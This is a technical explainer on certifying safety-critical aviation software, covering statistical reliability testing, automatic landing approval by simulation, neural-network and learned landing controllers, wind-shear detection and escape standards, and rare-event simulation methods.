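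Butler and Finelli argue that no such experiment could show whether aircraft programs fail independently. Researchers can study shared failures only in programs that fail often enough for them to see some. Suppose each program fails once in 100,000 hours, and two fail together once in 10 million hours. A test lasting 100 years would most likely include no shared failure, and engineers might conclude that the programs were independent. They would then calculate a failure rate hundreds of times too low. Even if Avizienis was right about the students, a developer could not use that to prove independence at a failure rate of one in a billion.

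Programs may also fail together even when their teams make no common mistake. Littlewood explains that some inputs are harder than others, so one program's failure is a sign that the input is difficult and that another program may fail too. The network in the earlier example fails only when a low sun shines on a wet runway, on 1 in 100 of such approaches and 1 in 100,000 overall. If a second network has the same weakness and failure rate, both will have trouble on the same approaches, which make up 1 in 1,000 landings. Even if their errors are independent in those conditions, they will fail together on 1/1,000 × 1/100 × 1/100 of landings, or 1 in 10 million. The pair is 100 times safer than one network, but its failure rate is still 100 times the limit. Multiplying the two networks' overall rates would wrongly give one shared failure in 10 billion landings, which is comfortably within the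 limit.

Littlewood proposes a multiplication that is easier to defend, for a complex main system with a backup simple enough to verify completely. Engineers multiply the main system's failure rate by the probability that the backup contains any fault, and assume that a faulty backup always fails when the main system does. The remaining assumption is that whether the backup has a fault is unrelated to when the main system fails. If the main system fails once in 10,000 demands (occasions on which it has to act) and there is a 1 in 100 chance that the backup is faulty, the combined figure is one in a million. To reach one in a billion with a network that fails once in 100,000 landings, the cargo fleet's developer would have to be 99.99 per cent sure that the backup had no faults, which is a very strong claim for any piece of engineering.

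### What every such figure assumes

All these calculations require the test conditions to match later use. Ladkin and Littlewood insist that the mix of inputs must be identical, not just similar. In their example, a particular combination of inputs switches software into a maintenance mode that stops its normal function. If that combination never occurred in the operating record but sometimes occurs in a new application, the software will fail there despite its clean history. The cargo fleet could likewise build up a long record at inland airports and then start flying to a coastal airport with wet runways and a low winter sun.

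Engineers may also not know which conditions matter. In another of Ladkin and Littlewood's cases, a developer assured the assessors that its software did not depend on satellite navigation signals in any way. When the assessors switched on a jammer, the software soon stopped working properly.

Somebody also has to recognize and report every failure. If a cargo pilot sees the aircraft drifting to the left, takes over and lands normally, the airline's records may show an uneventful flight. A hundred unreported cases like this would add no failures to the record.

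The landings also have to be independent. Thirty landings at the same airport on the same foggy evening provide much less evidence than thirty landings in different places. Salako and Muhammad note that even small departures from independence can greatly change a conservative result. When prior evidence is weak, additional successful runs can even reduce confidence, according to *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022). A long series of successes may mean that the system is reliable, but a slightly inadequate system would also produce one if the runs were very similar.

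### Which hours count after an update

The 3/*n* formula assumes that the system stays the same. Fixing a fault can introduce a new one, and Littlewood points out that there is no limit to how much worse the new fault could make the software. His cautious solution is to treat the corrected program as a new one and count only the failure-free time since the last change. If the cargo fleet's developer retrained the network every year, the count would never exceed 100,000 landings.

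That rule discards a lot of evidence, since most updates are small and meant to improve the software. Zhao and colleagues calculate how much of the old record an assessor may keep. In their example, a car has driven 69 million miles without a death, just enough to show that it is as safe as a human driver. The developer then updates the software. If the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse, all the old miles count and it needs no more testing. If the assessor is 99 per cent sure, the new version needs another 19 million miles. At 80 per cent, it needs about 170 million, more than the original version did.

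The last figure is so high because the assessor was 90 per cent confident that the original version met its engineering goal, but can judge the new version only by comparison with the old one. A longer record for the old version helps only up to a point. After that, it suggests that the old version was exceptionally good, which makes it more likely that the update made the system worse.

Changing where a system operates raises the same difficulty. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) observes that assessors often keep all the earlier evidence or none of it, and proposes giving it partial weight in a conservative Bayesian calculation. The assessor must still justify the weight. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes a related approach called confidence bootstrapping, in which a developer puts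 vehicles into service in stages and uses safe operation at each stage to support the next. Evidence from service can eventually show a very low failure rate, but the regulator has to approve the system first.

### Where the calculation is still useful

Aviation standards avoid assigning failure rates to software, but engineers still have to enter something in the fault tree. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014) shows how a careless entry can mislead them. In its example, a system fails if a single mechanical part fails, or if a program and its mechanical backup both fail. The single part has a failure rate of 1 in 100,000, and the backup has a rate of 1 in 100. If engineers follow a common practice and give the program an absurdly low rate, such as 10⁻³¹, the single part appears to be the main danger. If they can justify only 1 in 100 for the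 program, it and its backup fail together once in 10,000 times, which is ten times as often as the single part. Engineers should then improve that pair first, and a rough estimate of the program's failure rate is enough to show this.

Some programs are small enough for engineers to test every input. Ashmore, who worked at Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, estimates that a 32-core computer could test all of the roughly 134 million possible inputs to a function that takes three 8-bit numbers and three yes-or-no values within a day. That might cover a simple monitor that compares a few readings, but it would not cover a network that reads images, because even a 10-by-10 grid of black and white pixels has more than 10³⁰ possible patterns. Ashmore concedes that continuously running software is difficult to test. Showing a failure rate of one in a million per hour with 99 per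 cent confidence would take 4.6 million hours, which he considers barely plausible.

Statistical testing has worked where the target was modest. The original target for the software that shuts down the reactor at Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, was no more than one failure in 10,000 demands. Littlewood reports that the experts who reviewed the evidence would accept only a weaker claim, 1 in 1,000, which proved sufficient when engineers re-examined the safety of the whole plant. After licensing, engineers ran a test of the size needed to support the original figure with 99 per cent confidence, which is about 46,000 demands without a failure.

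The cargo fleet's developer could try the same division of labour and require the network alone to fail no more than once in 100,000 landings. Demonstrating that rate would take 300,000 landings without a failure, or three years of flying with pilots watching. If the developer were already 90 per cent confident that the true rate was a hundred times lower, the conservative method would shorten the test to about nine months.

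An independent safeguard would then have to catch all but 1 in 10,000 of the network's errors. To show this by testing, the developer would need about 30,000 errors for the safeguard to catch. A network that makes one error in 100,000 landings would take 3 billion landings to produce them, the same number as before. The developer would have to provoke errors artificially instead, and show that they resemble the errors the network makes in service.

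## Showing that an automatic landing system is safe enough

Engineers would need 3 million landings to prove by flight tests alone that an aircraft touches down outside the permitted part of the runway less than once in a million times. European and American regulators approve automatic landing systems to roughly that standard after about 100 test landings. Simulation supplies most of the remaining evidence. Engineers can rely on it because they know how the aircraft, its guidance and the wind behave, and can check the results against real landings.

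### From the radio beam to the runway

Most automatic landings use the instrument landing system (ILS), whose two radio beams mark the centreline and the descent path. Each beam carries two tones, at 90 and 150 hertz, one aimed slightly to each side of the intended path. On the path, the aircraft receives both at equal strength. If it drifts left of the centreline, the 90-hertz tone becomes stronger, and the difference in strength gives the autopilot the size and direction of the error.

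An airliner descending a 3-degree slope at 70 metres per second loses height at about 3.7 metres per second, which is too fast for touchdown. Near the ground it therefore flares, raising its nose to slow the descent. The software takes its height from the radio altimeter, which measures how long a radio signal takes to return from the ground. A simple flare rule, with illustrative numbers, is

descent rate = (*h* + 2.7) / 4

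where *h* is the height in metres and the rate is in metres per second. The flare begins at 12 metres, where the rule gives the same 3.7 metres per second as the slope. At touchdown the rate is 0.7. The manoeuvre takes about seven seconds, so a tailwind of 5 metres per second moves the touchdown point some 35 metres down the runway.

In a crosswind, the aircraft approaches with its nose turned partly into the wind, and the system has to line it up with the runway before the wheels touch. During the roll-out, the system keeps following the centreline beam, steering first with the rudder and then with the nose wheel as the rudder becomes ineffective.

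### Faults close to the ground

A landing system needs more than one channel, each a set of sensors and computers that can work out the control commands. In a fail-passive system, two channels typically check each other. If they disagree, the system disconnects and leaves the aircraft flying steadily, so that the pilot can land or go around. A fail-operational system completes the landing after a single fault. It may have three channels, so that two can outvote the third, or two pairs of channels, with the channels in each pair checking each other.

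The FAA assesses fail-operational systems over a critical period, the descent from 200 feet (61 metres) to touchdown, which takes about 20 seconds at the speeds above. A channel that fails once in 10,000 hours has about a 1 in 1.8 million chance of failing in those 20 seconds. The chance that two of three independent channels fail is about one in a trillion. But if every fault stayed hidden for ten hours, one channel might already have failed before the approach, and the chance of losing two would be 3,600 times higher. The FAA therefore requires developers to account for hidden faults that exist before the critical period begins.

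### The British target

Britain did much of the early work. The Blind Landing Experimental Unit, a government research group formed in 1945, found that the centreline beams of the time were too irregular near the ground. It instead laid electric cables beside the runway and steered aircraft by the cables' magnetic field. On 10 June 1965 a British European Airways Trident arriving in London from Paris made the first automatic touchdown on a commercial passenger flight.

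The Air Registration Board, then Britain's airworthiness authority, had to decide how safe an automatic landing should be. Roughly one ordinary landing in a million ended in a fatal accident. The board wanted automatic landings to be ten times safer, so it set a target of one fatal accident in 10 million landings. For the invented cargo fleet, that would mean one fatal accident a century. British regulators soon applied similar reasoning to Concorde's systems.

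American regulators lowered the weather limits for landing in small steps. The FAA circular *AC 120-28A* (1971), which dealt with the first stage of Category III, describes a "gradual, conservative reduction in landing minimums". Category III is the lowest-visibility class of landing, in which the pilot either doesn't need to see the runway before touchdown or doesn't need to see it until the aircraft is below 100 feet (30 metres).

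### Limits on the touchdown

The current European rules are in EASA's *CS-AWO Issue 2* (2022). The American counterpart was the FAA's *AC 120-28D* (1999), which took the first steps towards common criteria with Europe, until the FAA cancelled it on 20 May 2026. Its technical criteria are now in the FAA's *Airworthiness Approval of Airborne Systems used for Takeoff, Precision Approach, Landing* (2026). A 2018 circular covers an airline's permission to fly such approaches.

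Both agencies require automatic landing to be at least as safe as manual landing. The developer may not justify a higher risk per automatic landing by showing that the system is seldom used. Even if an airline lands automatically only once in 50 flights, each of those landings must meet the full standard.

EASA gives these acceptable probabilities per landing:

| Touchdown error | All conditions varying normally | One condition held at its worst |
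|---|---|---|
| Short: less than 60 m beyond the start of the runway | 1 in a million | 1 in 100,000 |
| Long: more than 823 m beyond the start, or 914 m in the worst condition | 1 in a million | 1 in 100,000 |
| Off-centre: outer wheels more than 21 m from the centreline of a 45 m runway | 1 in a million | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hard: load above the structural limit | 1 in a million | 1 in 100,000 |
| Banked: wing tip, engine or propeller touches before the wheels | 1 in 10 million | 1 in a million |

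The limits in the second column prevent a developer from using a good average to hide a dangerous condition. Suppose 1 flight in 100 has its cargo loaded as far forward as the rules allow, and almost all long landings happen on those flights. The average could be one long landing in a million while the rate on those flights was 1 in 10,000, ten times what the second column permits. For wind, EASA adjusts the limit according to how often pilots encounter wind of a given strength.

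The FAA uses the same average limits but applies looser ones, mostly 1 in 100,000, to landings on satellite guidance that contains an undetected error.

These probabilities are far higher than one in a billion because they describe the normal scatter of a working system, and an aircraft that touches down slightly outside the limits usually stays on the runway. Equipment faults must meet the stricter limits for failure conditions. The FAA requires any malfunction that prevents both a safe landing and a go-around to be extremely improbable, meaning one in a billion, unless the system detects it and warns the pilot in time.

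### Combining simulation with real landings

The developer builds a computer model of the aircraft, its control software, the guidance signals and the wind. The developer then uses Monte Carlo simulation to run many landings, with the conditions for each drawn at random. EASA's list of conditions includes weight, centre of gravity, flap setting, turbulence, wind shear, errors in the guidance signals and manufacturing tolerances. The simulation varies each condition as often and as widely as engineers expect it to vary in service. The developer then repeats the simulations with one condition fixed at its worst value.

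Some of the required cases concern the ground before the runway. A radio altimeter measures the height above whatever is directly below, which may not be level with the runway. EASA and the FAA both have developers examine the case of a 6-metre sea wall 60 metres before the start of the runway. As the aircraft crosses the wall, the measured height suddenly drops by 6 metres, just before or after the flare begins.

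Developers check the simulation model against real landings, and EASA says they have typically flown about 100. They should test the system in the full steady wind used in the simulation. If they don't encounter wind that strong, EASA may accept four landings in at least 80 per cent of that wind speed, provided the system has a margin of control left and the recorded flights match the simulated ones.

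EASA also limits how far a developer may extrapolate to high airports, where aircraft must fly faster in the thinner air to get the same lift. Typically, 10 to 15 test landings at 5,000 feet, combined with simulation, can support approval up to 8,000 feet. Approval for 10,000 feet requires tests at 9,000 feet. EASA gives no credit for simulation at 11,000 feet and above.

### A touchdown example

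Suppose an aircraft touches down on average 450 metres beyond the start of the runway, with a standard deviation of 75 metres. The limit for a long landing, 823 metres, is almost five standard deviations beyond the average. If touchdown distances follow a normal distribution, the aircraft will exceed the limit about once in 3 million landings, a third as often as the requirement allows.

A detailed simulation may be too slow to run several million landings. Engineers then run fewer, fit a curve to the results, and use the curve's tail, the part far from the average, to estimate how often extreme landings happen. This estimate depends heavily on the curve they choose.

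Imagine that the scatter is really a mixture. On nine landings in ten the air is fairly calm and the standard deviation is 65 metres. On the tenth it is gusty and the standard deviation is 135 metres. The overall average and standard deviation are still 450 and 75 metres, but extreme landings are much more common:

| Touchdown beyond | Bell curve | Mixture of calm and gusty landings |
|---|---|---|
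| 600 m | 1 in 44 | 1 in 44 |
| 675 m | 1 in 740 | 1 in 200 |
| 823 m | 1 in 3 million | 1 in 3,500 |

The cargo fleet would average one long landing every 30 years under the bell curve and 29 a year under the mixture. A hundred test landings would probably not reveal the difference, since about two would pass 600 metres in either case and most likely none would pass 675.

The estimated rate of long landings could be wrong even if the bell curve is correct, because a standard deviation measured from 100 landings could easily be 12 per cent too low. If the true value were 85 metres instead of 75, the rate would be about 1 in 175,000 instead of 1 in 3 million.

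Developers avoid much of this problem by simulating the cause of the scatter. If the wind model includes gusty days in the right proportion, the simulated landings will include their effect, and engineers don't have to guess it from the shape of a curve. This aircraft would also fail the worst-condition test. In gusty air, 1 in 3,400 of its landings would touch down beyond 914 metres, while the test allows about 1 in 100,000.

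### Why the method works for radio guidance

The simulation is only as accurate as its model, and conventional automatic landing is unusually easy to model. Engineers have measured how the aircraft responds to its controls and to gusts, and the same equations describe its response in mild and severe conditions. Regulators have also built standard wind models from long records of wind at airports.

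The guidance is predictable too. International standards limit the errors in the beams, and monitors on the ground shut down a faulty transmitter or switch to another within a set time. The developer can therefore simulate both the normal errors and the largest one likely to go undetected. Airports restrict vehicles and aircraft near the transmitters in low visibility because large metal objects distort the signal.

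Finally, engineers can read the control rules. For example, they can see from the flare formula above that a height reading 1 metre too high adds 0.25 metres per second to the descent rate. Small changes in the formula's inputs cause small changes in its output, so the system is unlikely to behave unexpectedly in winds between two that were tested.

Regulators ask for different evidence when part of the system, such as a human pilot, has no such equations. Some aircraft show landing guidance on a transparent display in front of the pilot, who flies the landing by hand. The FAA typically expects at least 1,000 simulated and 100 real landings for a new display system, flown by pilots of varied experience. Even 1,000 landings without a failure would show only that the failure rate is below about 3 in 1,000. Regulators' remaining confidence presumably comes from long experience with trained pilots,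 which they don't have with a new neural network.

### Replacing the beam with a camera

Much of the method would still apply if the cargo fleet's camera and network replaced the radio beams. The aircraft would respond to gusts in the same way, and the same wind models and touchdown limits would still be suitable. If conventional software still flew the aircraft, people could still read its control rules.

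A developer who used a neural network to locate the runway would lose the established model of guidance errors. The detailed European and American criteria cover radio beams and satellite guidance with a ground station at the airport. The FAA does allow a developer to define the flight path by sensing the runway's surface, lights or markings, if the developer can show that this is feasible. But no international standard limits how far glare from a low sun may shift a network's estimate of the runway's position, and a ground monitor can't shut off glare as it can a faulty radio beam.

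A simulation built on the network's ordinary errors could miss rare, large ones. Suppose the network's sideways error usually has a standard deviation of 2 metres, but once in 100,000 landings it places the runway 40 metres to one side. If the developer models the error as a bell curve, a 40-metre error is 20 standard deviations from the average and will not appear in any practical number of simulated landings. The simulation will predict almost no off-centre touchdowns, even though they will happen about once in 100,000 landings, ten times the average limit. A programme of 100 test landings has a 99.9 per cent chance of missing the problem.

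Fitting a tail distribution to the ordinary errors wouldn't help either, because the large error has a different cause. To include the large error, the developer would have to simulate the camera's view using realistic images of the unusual conditions that confuse the network.

Extra channels give less protection when they run copies of the same network, because the copies share its weaknesses. Averaging successive images won't remove an error that glare causes in all of them.

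### A statistical test for learned controllers

A developer could also replace the readable control rules with a learned component. In *Bayesian Deployment Approval for Learned Landing Controllers under Finite Rollout Validation*, Jiang and Yang (2026) propose a rule for deciding when such a controller has passed enough simulated landings. They trained their controllers by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries different actions and learns to favour those that earn a higher score.

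Jiang and Yang's simulated vehicle moves in two dimensions and lands on two legs. A landing counts as safe only if it meets limits on position, vertical and horizontal speed, and pitch angle, and both legs make proper contact. They saved 12 versions of the controller at different stages of training, ten trained with a method called PPO and two with another called SAC. They tested each version on up to 100 landings with random disturbances and starting conditions.

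The controller has to land safely at least 95 per cent of the time. The test begins by treating every success rate as equally plausible. After *S* safe and *F* unsafe landings, the plausibility of a success rate *p* is proportional to

*p*^*S* (1 − *p*)^*F*

From this the assessor calculates the probability that *p* is at least 0.95. The assessor approves the controller if that probability reaches 95 per cent and rejects it if the probability falls to 5 per cent. Otherwise testing continues. The assessor cannot decide before 30 landings, and testing stops at 100.

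The test rejected nine versions, left two undecided and approved one. Five of the results show the pattern:

| Controller and training steps | Safe landings | Probability of meeting the 95% target | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, 2 million | 89.8% | 1% | Rejected after 32 landings |
| PPO, 7 million | 94.1% | 24% | Undecided after 100 |
| PPO, 8 million | 87.2% | 0.05% | Rejected after 30 |
| PPO, 10 million | 95.7% | 57% | Undecided after 100 |
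| SAC, 2 million | 99.0% | 96% | Approved after 74 |

Under a simpler rule that accepted any controller with more than 95 per cent safe landings, the PPO version trained for 10 million steps would have passed, although the chance that it met the target was only slightly above 50 per cent. The PPO results also show that more training can make a controller worse. Some unsafe landings earned high scores during testing.

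The approval after 74 landings doesn't follow from the stated rule. The controller should have passed after 58 landings if it had no failures, and would have needed 92 if it had one early failure.

The larger limitation is the 95 per cent target, which the cargo fleet could meet with 5,000 unsafe landings a year. The FAA also uses 95 per cent in its landing criteria, but as the minimum share of test approaches that continue to a successful landing. The rest can end in a safe go-around. If Jiang and Yang tightened their target to one unsafe landing in a million, the same rule would require about 3 million landings without a failure.

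A computer could probably run 3 million landings in a simulator as simple as Jiang and Yang's. But they acknowledge that the simulator is a low-fidelity model that doesn't attempt to reproduce the dynamics of a certified aircraft, and that a controller may perform very differently in conditions they didn't sample. They also made no real landings to check the simulator against, so even 3 million successes would show only how the controller behaves in the simulator.

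## Testing the response to wind shear

Wind shear is a change in the wind's speed or direction along the aircraft's path. Severe cases are rare and short, and no two are the same. Developers can check a simulated landing against 100 real ones, but flying 100 low approaches through severe wind shear to check a simulated escape would be too dangerous. Regulators therefore rely largely on simulated storms when they approve equipment that responds to wind shear.

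### How a microburst brings an aircraft down

The usual cause is a microburst, a column of sinking air under a storm cloud that hits the ground and spreads outwards. An aircraft flying through the middle meets a headwind, then the sinking air, then a tailwind. The headwind raises the aircraft's airspeed (its speed relative to the air) and lifts it above the approach path, so the pilot may reduce thrust. Seconds later the aircraft is sinking and losing airspeed, and jet engines need several seconds to return to full power. The Flight Safety Foundation (1990) counted about 650 passenger deaths in 35 wind-shear accidents since 1964.

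A pilot can trade height for airspeed, or airspeed for height, so engineers add the two together as a single quantity called energy height:

*E* = *h* + *V*²/2*g*

Here *h* is the height, *V* is the airspeed and *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. The danger of a microburst is that it removes energy faster than the engines can replace it. Proctor, Hinton and Bowles (2000), in *A Windshear Hazard Index*, explain how to measure this with the F-factor, which Bowles developed at NASA:

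*F* = (d*U*/d*t*)/*g* − *w*/*V*

*U* is the tailwind and *w* is the upward speed of the air, so a growing tailwind and a downdraught both make *F* larger. The energy height changes at the rate

d*E*/d*t* = *V* × [(*T* − *D*)/*W* − *F*]

where *T* is thrust, *D* is drag and *W* is weight. The term (*T* − *D*)/*W* is called the excess thrust. If *F* is greater than the excess thrust, the aircraft must lose height, airspeed or both, whatever the pilot does. Honeywell Aerospace's *Radar Corner* (2019) gives the example of an *F* of 0.15 lasting one nautical mile, which costs an aircraft 911 feet (278 metres) if the pilot doesn't begin an escape.

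Turbulence can produce a high *F* for a moment, but opposite values soon follow and cancel it. The FAA therefore averages *F* over one kilometre. It considers an average above 0.1 hazardous and requires detection systems to alert at 0.13. These thresholds are close to what a heavy airliner can withstand. *The Relationship of an Integral Wind Shear Hazard to Aircraft Performance Limitations* (Lewis, Robinson and colleagues, 1994) calculates a limit of 0.12 for the least capable aircraft in the worst position.

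### A worked encounter

Suppose one of the invented cargo fleet's aircraft, a twin-engine jet, is 100 metres above the ground on approach at 75 metres per second. Over the next 20 seconds, a headwind of 10 metres per second turns into a tailwind of 10, in air that is sinking at 6 metres per second. Then

*F* = (20/20)/9.81 + 6/75 ≈ 0.10 + 0.08 = 0.18

The aircraft flies through 1,500 metres of air in that time, so the wind removes 0.18 × 1,500 = 270 metres of energy height.

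Lewis and colleagues assume that a typical twin-engine aircraft has an excess thrust of about −0.05 on approach and 0.17 at full power. They allow the pilot five seconds to react and the engines another five to reach full power. They also let a landing aircraft slow by 25 knots (13 metres per second), which in this example is equivalent to about 90 metres of height. The aircraft has to lose actual height to make up for anything beyond that.

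| When the pilot adds thrust | Energy gained from the engines | Net energy loss | Height lost after slowing down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before entry, with full power already set | 255 m | 15 m | None |
| 5 seconds after entry | 130 m | 140 m | 50 m |
| 10 seconds after entry | 47 m | 223 m | 133 m |

The aircraft survives a five-second delay with 50 metres to spare, but hits the ground after a ten-second one. This is a first approximation that leaves out the energy from the initial headwind, which would help, and assumes that the pilot exchanges airspeed for height perfectly.

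### Delta Air Lines flight 191

On 2 August 1985 a Lockheed L-1011 approaching Dallas/Fort Worth flew through rain beneath a thunderstorm. It entered a microburst and struck the ground about 1,900 metres short of the runway, according to the NTSB's *Delta Air Lines, Inc., Lockheed L-1011-385-1, N726DA*. The accident killed 137 people.

The aircraft was about 230 metres up when it entered the microburst. Its flight recorder shows that the wind first improved its performance. Proctor and colleagues calculated that *F* rose above 0.25 just before impact. Lewis and colleagues assumed an excess thrust of 0.15 at full power and found that, for nearly 40 seconds, the shear was too strong for the aircraft to hold level flight.

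On those figures, each second at approach thrust instead of full power reduced the aircraft's energy height by about 15 metres. A five-second delay would have used up a third of the height available. But even a quick response inside the microburst might not have been enough. The crew had a better opportunity earlier, when the first officer remarked on lightning straight ahead, but they continued the approach. The NTSB blamed that decision, along with poor training and the lack of up-to-date information about wind shear.

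### Approving the warning

American airlines must now carry wind-shear equipment on their jets. Section 121.358 lists older aircraft types that need more than a basic warning. Other older turbine-powered aircraft need at least an approved warning system, according to the text published by CustomsMobile. A warning system can be reactive or forward-looking.

A reactive system compares the aircraft's acceleration through the air with its acceleration over the ground, and treats the difference as a change in the wind. It can't give a warning until the aircraft is already in the shear. The FAA's equipment standard for such systems is TSO-C117. The European counterpart, EASA's *Airborne Wind Shear Warning and Escape Guidance Systems* (2020), sets these times for a warning, among others:

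| Average shear intensity | Duration | Required response |
|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 20 seconds | No warning |
| 0.105 | 10 seconds | Warning within 10 seconds |
| 0.175 | 6 seconds | Warning within 6.6 seconds |
| 0.27 | 5 seconds | Warning within 5.7 seconds |

The developer runs each of nine such conditions five times for horizontal wind and five times for vertical wind, with a different wind pattern in each of the five runs. This makes 90 runs in all. A system can meet the standard and still warn late. At 75 metres per second, a shear of 0.27 removes 115 metres of energy height in 5.7 seconds.

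EASA distinguishes between false warnings, which occur when the wind hasn't reached the threshold, and nuisance warnings, which are set off by harmless turbulence. It allows one false warning in 10,000 flight hours and one nuisance warning in 250 hours of simulated turbulence. It treats those 250 hours as equivalent to 3,000 flights. If every flight met turbulence like that, the cargo fleet could have about 33 nuisance warnings a year. Pilots would learn to ignore the system if it gave too many.

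EASA classes a missed wind shear as a major failure and limits unannounced system failures to one in 100,000 hours. The FAA's *Airworthiness Criteria for the Approval of Airborne Windshear Warning Systems* (1987) set about the same limit as EASA for false warnings, 1 in 10,000, and also applied it to warnings missed because of a hidden fault. In calculating these figures, the developer had to assume that the aircraft was certain to meet severe wind shear. Both agencies' limits mainly concern faulty equipment. A system that is working properly could still fail to recognize an unusual storm, and the evidence that it would recognize one comes from the test winds.

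A forward-looking system warns before the aircraft enters the shear. Most use Doppler radar, which measures how fast raindrops are moving towards or away from the aircraft. The radar can't measure the downdraught directly, so the software estimates it from the way the air spreads out. The system must also ignore moving objects on the ground, so the FAA's *Airworthiness Approval for Aircraft Weather Radar Systems* (2016) calls for test flights at airports with busy roads and taxiing aircraft nearby. The equipment standard for forward-looking systems is now part of TSO-C63. These systems block new warnings below 50 feet (15 metres) on landing, but a reactive system on the same aircraft must keep its own warning active.

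### Approving the escape

Escape guidance shows the pilot how far to raise the nose, or gives the same commands to the autopilot. The FAA found that pilots readily apply full thrust but may hesitate to give up airspeed to stop a descent, so the guidance has to overcome this natural reluctance. If the guidance also controls the autopilot or thrust automatically, the FAA's 1987 criteria call for an additional simulator demonstration.

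EASA compares the guidance with a simple rule: apply full thrust, raise the nose to 15 degrees, and lower it only as far as needed to stay at the point where the stall warning begins. The guidance must do at least as well as this rule across all the test storms. EASA doesn't set a minimum probability of survival, because the probability would depend mostly on which storms the test included.

The European standard has ten simulated downbursts. Their downdraughts range from about 280 to 2,750 metres in radius, and their strongest outflows from 11 to 27 metres per second. Each follows equations that conserve air, so the sinking air spreads out near the ground as it would in nature. For shear that the aircraft can't outclimb, EASA requires the guidance to bring it to the ground without a stall or excess speed. By then, the pilot has used all the available energy to stay airborne as long as possible.

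Tests of forward-looking systems need more detailed simulated storms, because they must include what the radar can detect. *Windshear Database for Forward-Looking Systems Certification* (Switzer, Proctor and colleagues, 1993) describes the set that NASA produced at the FAA's request. The seven cases include the Dallas accident, a Denver microburst with very little rain and a gust front in Montana. NASA generated them with a weather model that starts from measured or adjusted profiles of temperature, humidity and wind. Manufacturers combine these storms with a simulation of their radar and recordings of radar reflections from the ground.

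A shared set of storms allows regulators to compare systems fairly and repeat a test exactly. But the database holds nine snapshots of storms, so it can't fully test a system against a microburst that strengthens during the approach. The FAA also acknowledged in its 1987 criteria that an aircraft can cross a microburst in infinitely many ways, and that no single simulated wind field is likely to contain every combination found in nature. Passing the agreed cases doesn't establish how often a system would fail in storms in general.

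### NASA's flights into microbursts

In 1991 and 1992, NASA flew its Boeing 737 research aircraft through real microbursts and strong gust fronts near Denver and Orlando, making more than 75 passes at a safer height of 225 to 335 metres above the ground. The aircraft carried radar, a laser sensor and an infrared sensor to measure the wind ahead. Instruments on board then measured the wind it met, so the researchers could check the forecasts against those measurements.

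Proctor and colleagues report that the radar worked extremely well in both wet and dry microbursts. This supports the radar's estimate of *F*, including its indirect estimate of the downdraught. The flights provide much less evidence about how often a radar would miss a dangerous storm. By the 3/*n* formula, even 75 passes without a miss would show only that it misses fewer than about 4 per cent of such storms. The flights also didn't test an escape close to the ground.

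*Certification methodology applied to the NASA experimental radar system* concludes that the probabilities of missed and false alerts are nearly impossible to obtain by experiment, so it uses analysis and simulation instead. The flights make the simulation more credible because they show that the radar can measure real microbursts.

### Avoiding what an aircraft can't escape

In microburst accidents, *F* has ranged from about 0.2 to 0.36, which is more than most airliners can overcome. A system that responds perfectly after entering such a microburst may still crash, so approval has to cover the decision to stay out of it.

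Suppose system A enters every dangerous microburst it meets and escapes from 95 per cent of them. System B avoids 90 per cent and escapes from only 80 per cent of the rest. In 100 dangerous microbursts, A crashes five times and B twice. A test that began inside the microburst would measure only escapes, so it would wrongly rank A as safer.

In a 1994 accident at Charlotte, a USAir DC-9 met wind shear with an *F* of about 0.3. NASA later recreated the storm and simulated the same approach with NASA's own radar on board. The radar gave a warning more than 30 seconds before the encounter, which might have let the crew avoid the wind shear.

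In Electronic Design's *Making The Skies Safer*, Bowles said that wind-shear accidents had fallen from one a year to one every ten years since NASA's programme developed its detection system. Better pilot training and airport radar probably also contributed to the decline.

The cargo fleet's neural network would not help with this decision. It could locate the runway perfectly throughout the approach and still guide the aircraft into a microburst. Another system would have to detect the wind shear and command a go-around.

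### Estimating rare crashes in simulation

Engineers can test how a system behaves in an agreed set of storms, but to estimate how often it would crash in service, they also need a model of how often different winds occur. Suppose aircraft in the cargo fleet meet a severe microburst on 1 landing in 100,000, about once a year, and crash in 1 in 20 of those encounters. The crash rate from severe microbursts is then 1 in 2 million landings.

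With plain Monte Carlo simulation, engineers would need to simulate about 100 million landings to see 50 crashes. If each landing took one second to compute, a single processor would need more than three years, almost all of it spent on uneventful landings.

Importance sampling makes the dangerous conditions more common in the simulation, then corrects for the change. Suppose engineers put a severe microburst in half of 2,000 simulated landings:

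1. About 1,000 landings include a severe microburst, and 50 of them end in a crash.
2. A severe microburst has a real probability of 1/100,000 but a simulated probability of 1/2. Each crash therefore receives a weight of (1/100,000) ÷ (1/2) = 1/50,000.
3. The estimated crash rate is 50 × (1/50,000) ÷ 2,000, or 1 in 2 million.

This gives the same answer with 50,000 times fewer landings. With 50 crashes, the estimate should be within about 30 per cent of the true rate for the simulated system.

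The method can miss dangers that the engineers didn't expect. Suppose the system also crashes on 1 in a million ordinary landings because of an unrelated software mistake. There is a 99.9 per cent chance that none of the 1,000 ordinary landings in the simulation would end in such a crash. In that case, the estimate would still be about 1 in 2 million, although the true rate would be three times higher.

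### Searching for unexpected crashes

Adaptive stress testing looks for failures that engineers haven't thought of. Ritchie Lee, Mykel Kochenderfer and colleagues introduced it in 2015 and used it on the collision-avoidance system ACAS X. For a landing system, a search program would choose the disturbance at each moment, such as the next gust. It would earn a reward if the aircraft crashed, and lose points if the aircraft stayed well clear of danger or if the disturbances were improbable. Over many simulated landings, the program would learn to find the most likely sequences of disturbances that lead to a crash.

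The score for each disturbance is the logarithm of its probability, so adding the scores is the same as multiplying the probabilities. Suppose gusts follow a bell curve and are independent from one second to the next. Leaving out a constant, one gust of four standard deviations followed by three calm seconds scores −4²/2 = −8, while four gusts of 1.5 standard deviations score 4 × (−1.5²/2) = −4.5. If both sequences would cause a crash, the search ranks the four moderate gusts higher because they are about 33 times more likely, whereas an engineer who tested only extreme gusts might miss them.

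Finding a crash doesn't show how often crashes happen, because the program reports one likely route to a failure and the failure rate is the combined probability of every route. If the program finds nothing, the system may be safe or the search may have been too short. Engineers can combine the search with importance sampling by first searching for dangerous conditions and then sampling those conditions more often.

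Neither method can correct a wrong wind model. If severe microbursts really occur on 1 landing in 10,000, the crash rate in the earlier example is ten times the estimate, and more simulated landings won't reveal the mistake. A search program that can choose every gust may also find crashes in winds that no storm could produce. Engineers can prevent that by letting the program vary only the size, strength and position of a realistic microburst, but then it will miss crashes in storms with a different shape.

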